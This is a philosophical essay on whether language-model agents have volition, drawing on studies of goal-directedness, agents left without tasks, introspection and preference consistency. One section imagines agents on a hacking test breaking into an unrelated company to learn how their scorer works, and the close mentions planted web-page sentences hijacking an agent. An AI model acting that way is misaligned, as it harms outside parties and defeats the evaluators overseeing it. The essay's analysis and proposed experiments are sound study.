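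Martela says these agents have "functional free will", which he distinguishes from "physical free will", in which intentions alter physical chains of causes. List objects that this label could make functional free will sound like a lesser kind. In his view, free will exists only at the level of agents and choices, so there is no physical kind for it to fall short of. List says he aims to provide a way of thinking about the question, not to show that current AI systems have free will.

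ZME Science's *Does AI have free will?* reports that Martela relies on observation from outside because we can never really observe anything from the inside. That is a poor reason when the subject is AI, since researchers can read and change every number in a model. Martela also compares an AI agent to a dog that attacks a child. We blame the dog and train it, but its owner remains responsible. The comparison works better for volition than for blame, because we can say that the dog selects and starts the attack without deciding what the dog or its owner deserves.

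### Measuring the blocks again

An agent with volition should use its abilities to pursue its goals. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) measured how far models do this when given a goal. They objected that earlier measures often did not separate goal-directedness from skill. A weak player, for example, may lose to a strong one despite trying just as hard.

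In one task, a model had to build the tallest tower it could from two simulated blocks, choosing from three, four or five. The blocks were between 5 and 10 centimetres tall. The model could measure each one as often as it liked, but each measurement was typically out by about 10%. In a separate task, it had only to work out the height of one block. The researchers used its errors there to simulate the towers it would build if it always measured that well. Its score was:

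Goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

Suppose two blocks picked at random make a tower 15 centimetres tall on average. A model could average 17 if it measured as well as it was able to, but its actual towers average 16.5. Its score is its actual gain over random choice, 1.5, divided by its possible gain, 2, which is 0.75. A model that measured as well as it was able to would score 1, even if it could not measure very well.

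Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most scored below 1 on at least some tasks, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to 1. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was only a step towards building a tower. Like Locke's drunkard, who saw the better course but took the other, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably measure them several times, and continued without doing so.

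The models ranked in roughly the same order on four different tasks, which suggests that goal-directedness is a fairly general feature of a model. But the models are now old, and the researchers left out "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, because these often made up the simulation's replies. They also assessed only the pursuit of the goal in the prompt. If developers trained a model to keep its answers short, it might stop measuring early because it is pursuing brevity as well as height.

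One of their results resembles outcome devaluation in rats. Gemini 2.0 Flash built worse towers when the researchers told it "your answer doesn't matter, so why bother", and better ones when they told it to "really go for it". The model may have made less effort because the result had lost its value, or it may have treated the first remark as an instruction to be careless. The rat experiments avoid this ambiguity because the rats received no instructions. A closer equivalent would let an agent learn from one document that a tool produces a certain report, and from another that nobody needs the report any more. If the agent then stopped using the tool without being told to, it would have combined the two facts as the rats did.

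### Ten cycles with nothing to do

Pursuing a given goal doesn't require much initiative. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) looked for initiative by giving agents no task. He ran six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google three times each, with ten cycles per run. After each cycle, the software restarted the agent with its own last message as input. The agent could save notes and write to a human operator, who replied but did not start conversations.

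All 18 runs produced sustained activity, which Szeider sorted into three patterns. In seven runs, the agent set up a project and worked on it. One agent running OpenAI's o3 studied ant colonies and devised an algorithm in which simulated ants leave a "negative pheromone" to warn others away from bad routes. It then wrote the code and found four bugs by reading it through. In four runs, the agent experimented on itself. One running Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted that it would begin its next cycle by writing to the operator, but it began by reading its notes. In the other seven, the agent mostly wrote philosophy about its own nature.

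The o3 agent chose ants as its topic without being asked to, but it is less clear that it started anything itself. The software restarted it every time, with standing instructions that it was "designed for continuous exploration" and "must proactively choose what to explore", so doing nothing would have meant disobeying. Libet's students were in a similar position, because they had agreed to move and had only to choose when. A stronger test of initiative would be to let the agent end the run, tell it that doing nothing was just as acceptable, and see whether it still began a project.

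The operator also had some influence. When the Gemini agent asked about its purpose, the operator said the aim was to see what emerges when an agent is free to investigate what interests it. Agents running Claude Sonnet 4 wrote to the operator more than eight times per run on average, while those running o3 did so less than once. The o3 agents' projects are therefore better evidence of initiative than conversations in which a person kept answering.

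### An attack nobody asked for

An agent with a task may also do something that nobody requested. For example, a group of agents taking a test of their hacking skills might break into the computers of an unrelated company. Their messages to one another might suggest that they want to find out how the test's scorer works.

If that is their motive, the attack serves a goal connected with the test, but it can still show initiative. A person can show initiative in choosing the means to an end that somebody else has set, and most employees who show any initiative do so in this way. For example, a salesman whose manager tells him to win a contract might break into the buyer's office to find out how she will judge the bids. The manager gave him the goal, but he chose the burglary and started it.

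An action can therefore be volitional even if the agent didn't invent its final goal, but it must depend on what the agent stands to achieve. Experimenters could check whether the attack does by repeating the test in a sealed simulation, with the scoring rules printed in the instructions. If the agents then left the simulated company alone, the original attack was probably a way to learn the rules. If they attacked it anyway, they might have had another goal, or training might have given them a habit of probing whatever scores them. Telling them that nobody would score the run would help to separate these possibilities, because a habit should persist even when no score is at stake.

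If some agents took no part, this would suggest that the task did not make an attack inevitable, although those agents might have seen different messages from the others. An agent that proposed the attack would have shown more initiative than one that read the proposal and joined in.

### A word planted in a reply

Initiative is not enough for volition if the action doesn't belong to the agent. In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026), the engineer Joseph Keshet argues that language models own nothing they produce. He holds that moral responsibility requires an agent to take its actions as its own and to have thoughts that mean something to it. A person who sees a dog in a yard where there is none is mistaken, but a thermometer with the wrong reading is only malfunctioning, because the reading means something only to the people who use it. He thinks the same is true of a language model's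 outputs.

The title refers to how a program picks the next token. The program can always take the most probable token, or it can draw one at random according to the probabilities, in which case the same prompt may lead to different answers. Keshet is right that such randomness does not amount to choosing, but it doesn't rule choosing out either. Suppose a model gives a 98% probability to a command that saves a file and 2% to one that deletes it. The random draw settles which command the agent issues, but it doesn't explain why saving was so much more likely. If the model reversed those figures when told that the file contained a virus, the part of the system that sets the probabilities would be responding to reasons.

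Keshet anticipates the objection that some models write out several solutions and compare them, and replies that even such a model only selects by likelihood, consistency or an outside score, and doesn't recognise reasons as reasons. The disagreement is partly about levels of description, since a neuroscientist could also describe a committee member's deliberation without mentioning reasons. List cites an argument by Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann that a system trained only to predict text might develop something like beliefs, because an accurate picture of the world helps with prediction. They think whether models have beliefs is largely an empirical question.

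Keshet's description of training is also incomplete. He says that models learn to predict the next token in existing text and that sampling plays no part in training. Many current models also go through reinforcement learning, in which they produce answers and are trained to make high-scoring answers more likely. The results of their outputs have therefore shaped what these models do, though this doesn't show that their words mean anything to them.

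Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, tested one kind of ownership in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). He inserted an unrelated word, such as "bread" in a conversation about a crooked painting, into a Claude model's reply and asked the model whether it had meant to say that. The model usually called the word an accident. Lindsey then repeated the test, but this time he also added a pattern representing bread to the model's internal activity at a point before the reply. The model now tended to accept the word as intended and sometimes made up a reason for saying it.

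If the model had only been checking whether "bread" suited the conversation, the added pattern should have made little difference. It seems to have used some record of what it had been about to say. This resembles Desmurget's finding that a current in the parietal lobe made patients believe they had moved. In both cases, the sense of having acted depends on an internal signal that an experimenter can fake.

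This is weaker than human ownership. Lindsey described such abilities as unreliable and dependent on context, and in a separate test Claude Opus 4.1 detected a planted concept only about 20% of the time. Calling a word an accident is also not commitment in Keshet's sense, which includes being answerable for what one has said. But volition requires less than moral responsibility does. The girl with the anarchic hand knew that shutting the door was not her act, and it would have been just as foreign to her if nobody had ever held her responsible for anything.

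### Whether the same preferences return

If an agent's preferences changed at random from one moment to the next, it would be hard to say that its actions served them. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika, Xuwang Yin and colleagues tested whether language models' preferences are consistent by asking the models to choose between pairs of possible outcomes. A model that prefers A to B and B to C, for example, should also prefer A to C. The models' choices fitted a single ranking fairly well, and larger models were more consistent. However, the models were choosing between descriptions of outcomes, so the results don't show whether they would act on the same preferences.

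Szeider's runs provide a little evidence about what agents do. The table shows how he classified each one.

| Model | First run | Second run | Third run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Project | Project | Project |
| o3 | Project | Project | Project |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Philosophy | Philosophy | Philosophy |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Philosophy | Self-experiment | Self-experiment |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Philosophy | Self-experiment | Philosophy |
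| Grok 4 | Philosophy | Self-experiment | Project |

Three of the six models repeated the same pattern in all their runs. If each run had fallen into one of the three patterns at random, a model would have done so one time in nine. Szeider set the randomness in picking tokens very low, which may have made the runs more alike, but Grok 4 had the lowest setting and behaved differently each time. He also ran each model only three times, and drew up his categories from the same runs that he sorted into them.

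Szeider attributes the patterns to training data and the models' construction, not to real self-awareness. The patterns may still be preferences, just as a man who always orders the fish because his parents did has a stable preference with an obvious cause. It would be more informative to make project work slightly harder, for example by making the notes slow to save, and see whether GPT-5 persisted or switched to philosophy.

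### From rock to literate human

Chadderdon's scale ranks an agent by a series of questions, stopping at the first "no", so the rank depends heavily on how we interpret a few of them. The table shows how one agent, which has a language model, a memory, a loop and tools for handling files, ranks under four interpretations.

| Reading | First "no" | Rank | Example at that rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's request starts every run, so the agent does not act by itself | 0.1 | 0.0 | Rock |
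| The loop makes it act by itself, but only changes to the model count as learning | 2.0 | 1.1 | Pac-Man ghost |
| Saved notes count as learning, but files do not count as objects | 3.1 | 3.0 | Dog |
| Files count as objects, and the agent's words have meaning | None | 3.3 | Literate human |

The agent easily passes some of the tests. It reacts to its surroundings, appears to pursue goals, and changes them when the user gives it another task. The text in its context window serves as working memory, and its saved notes serve as long-term memory.

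The question about learning gets different answers because a model usually stays fixed while people use it. The agent that saved "avoid Fridays" still behaves differently, and usefully so, next month, as Chadderdon's test requires. It would be odd to say that a man with a poor memory had learned nothing just because he kept the information in a diary. But the agent's learning depends on the note, so if somebody deletes the file, the model goes back to suggesting Fridays.

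At step 2.3, the question is whether the agent evaluates several possibilities before acting. An agent can write out three possible dates and list what is wrong with each, but the list might have no effect on which one it picks. To test this, we could change one of the reasons, for example by editing the list to say the hall is closed on the Tuesday, and see whether the agent stops choosing Tuesday. Keshet would say that passing this test wouldn't show that the agent understood the reason. He would also answer "no" at step 3.2, which requires a language with meaning.

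Recording a separate answer for each test avoids jumping from treating a language-model agent like a rock to treating it like a literate human. On these tests, such agents are strong in language, memory and pursuing assigned goals, but it is doubtful whether they can start acting by themselves or learn without notes.

### Prompts, training and character

List quotes the philosopher Sven Nyholm, who held that we should not regard AI systems as acting on their own, because people "initiate, supervise, and manage" what the systems do. A self-driving car, for instance, stays where it is until someone gives it a destination. List replies that a system can make choices while it is active even if something else has to activate it, and he compares such a system to a hibernating animal. He also imagines a drone that watches a coastline for months and responds to threats nobody has foreseen.

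List's reply is right about selecting actions, but the animal comparison is a little generous, because a hedgehog wakes from hibernation without anyone prompting it. A better answer is that a prompt usually starts a run, not each action in it. The secretary did not ask the agent to write to the member who was away. The committee member's vote is also voluntary, even though she raises her arm only when the chair calls for a vote. Orseau and colleagues likewise treated a Go-playing network as an agent even though it only reacted to the board. The objection is strongest against a chatbot that answers one question and stops, and it weakens the longer an agent works without further instructions.

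Another objection is that an agent's goals come from training. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, argued that an agent's actions must depend on what it has learned and done as an individual. It is up to a cat whether it pushes a glass off the table, and its owner learns what to expect from that particular cat, whereas it is not up to a Mars rover whether to explore. They concluded that the language models of the time were not yet agents, but thought adding memory and other modules might be a way to make one.

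Training settles much of what an agent aims at, as natural selection and upbringing do for people. A more serious difficulty comes from Kenton and colleagues, who count a training process as an agent but generally not the fixed policy it produces. If an agent keeps using a broken tool because the tool worked in training, only the training process has adapted. But if the agent detects the failure and tries something else, as Voyager does when it revises its code, it has adapted during the run. An agent may adapt in one action and not in the next, so it's better to test particular actions than to give one verdict on the agent.

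A third objection is that a language-model agent has no self to maintain. Some may mean that it lacks organisational closure, because its parts do not make and repair one another. That condition is too strict, since it could also exclude a person with enough artificial organs. Others may mean that no lasting individual exists, because thousands of copies of one model can run at once and each may forget everything when it finishes. That would matter for promises and punishment, but volition requires an agent to last only long enough to select an action and carry it out. A man with severe amnesia can choose soup over salad, even though he will have forgotten the meal an hour later.

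The last objection is that a language model only plays a character. It has learned from human writing and continues a text as a helpful assistant might, so any goals belong to that character. This may explain why agents left alone so often write about their own nature, since people have written much fiction in which machines do that. It could also explain why Gemini built worse towers after being told that its answer didn't matter, as a discouraged character would.

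But when an agent plays an assistant who sends emails, real people receive them, whereas an actor who plays a poisoner harms no one. If the character's goals determine which emails the agent sends, they function as the system's own goals. The objection that the agent is only playing a character is stronger when the character is easy to replace. If one sentence in a web page can turn a careful assistant into a reckless one, the agent's earlier goals are a poor basis for predicting what it will do later. Experimenters can measure this by giving an agent a long task, planting such sentences along the way, and counting how often it continues the task.
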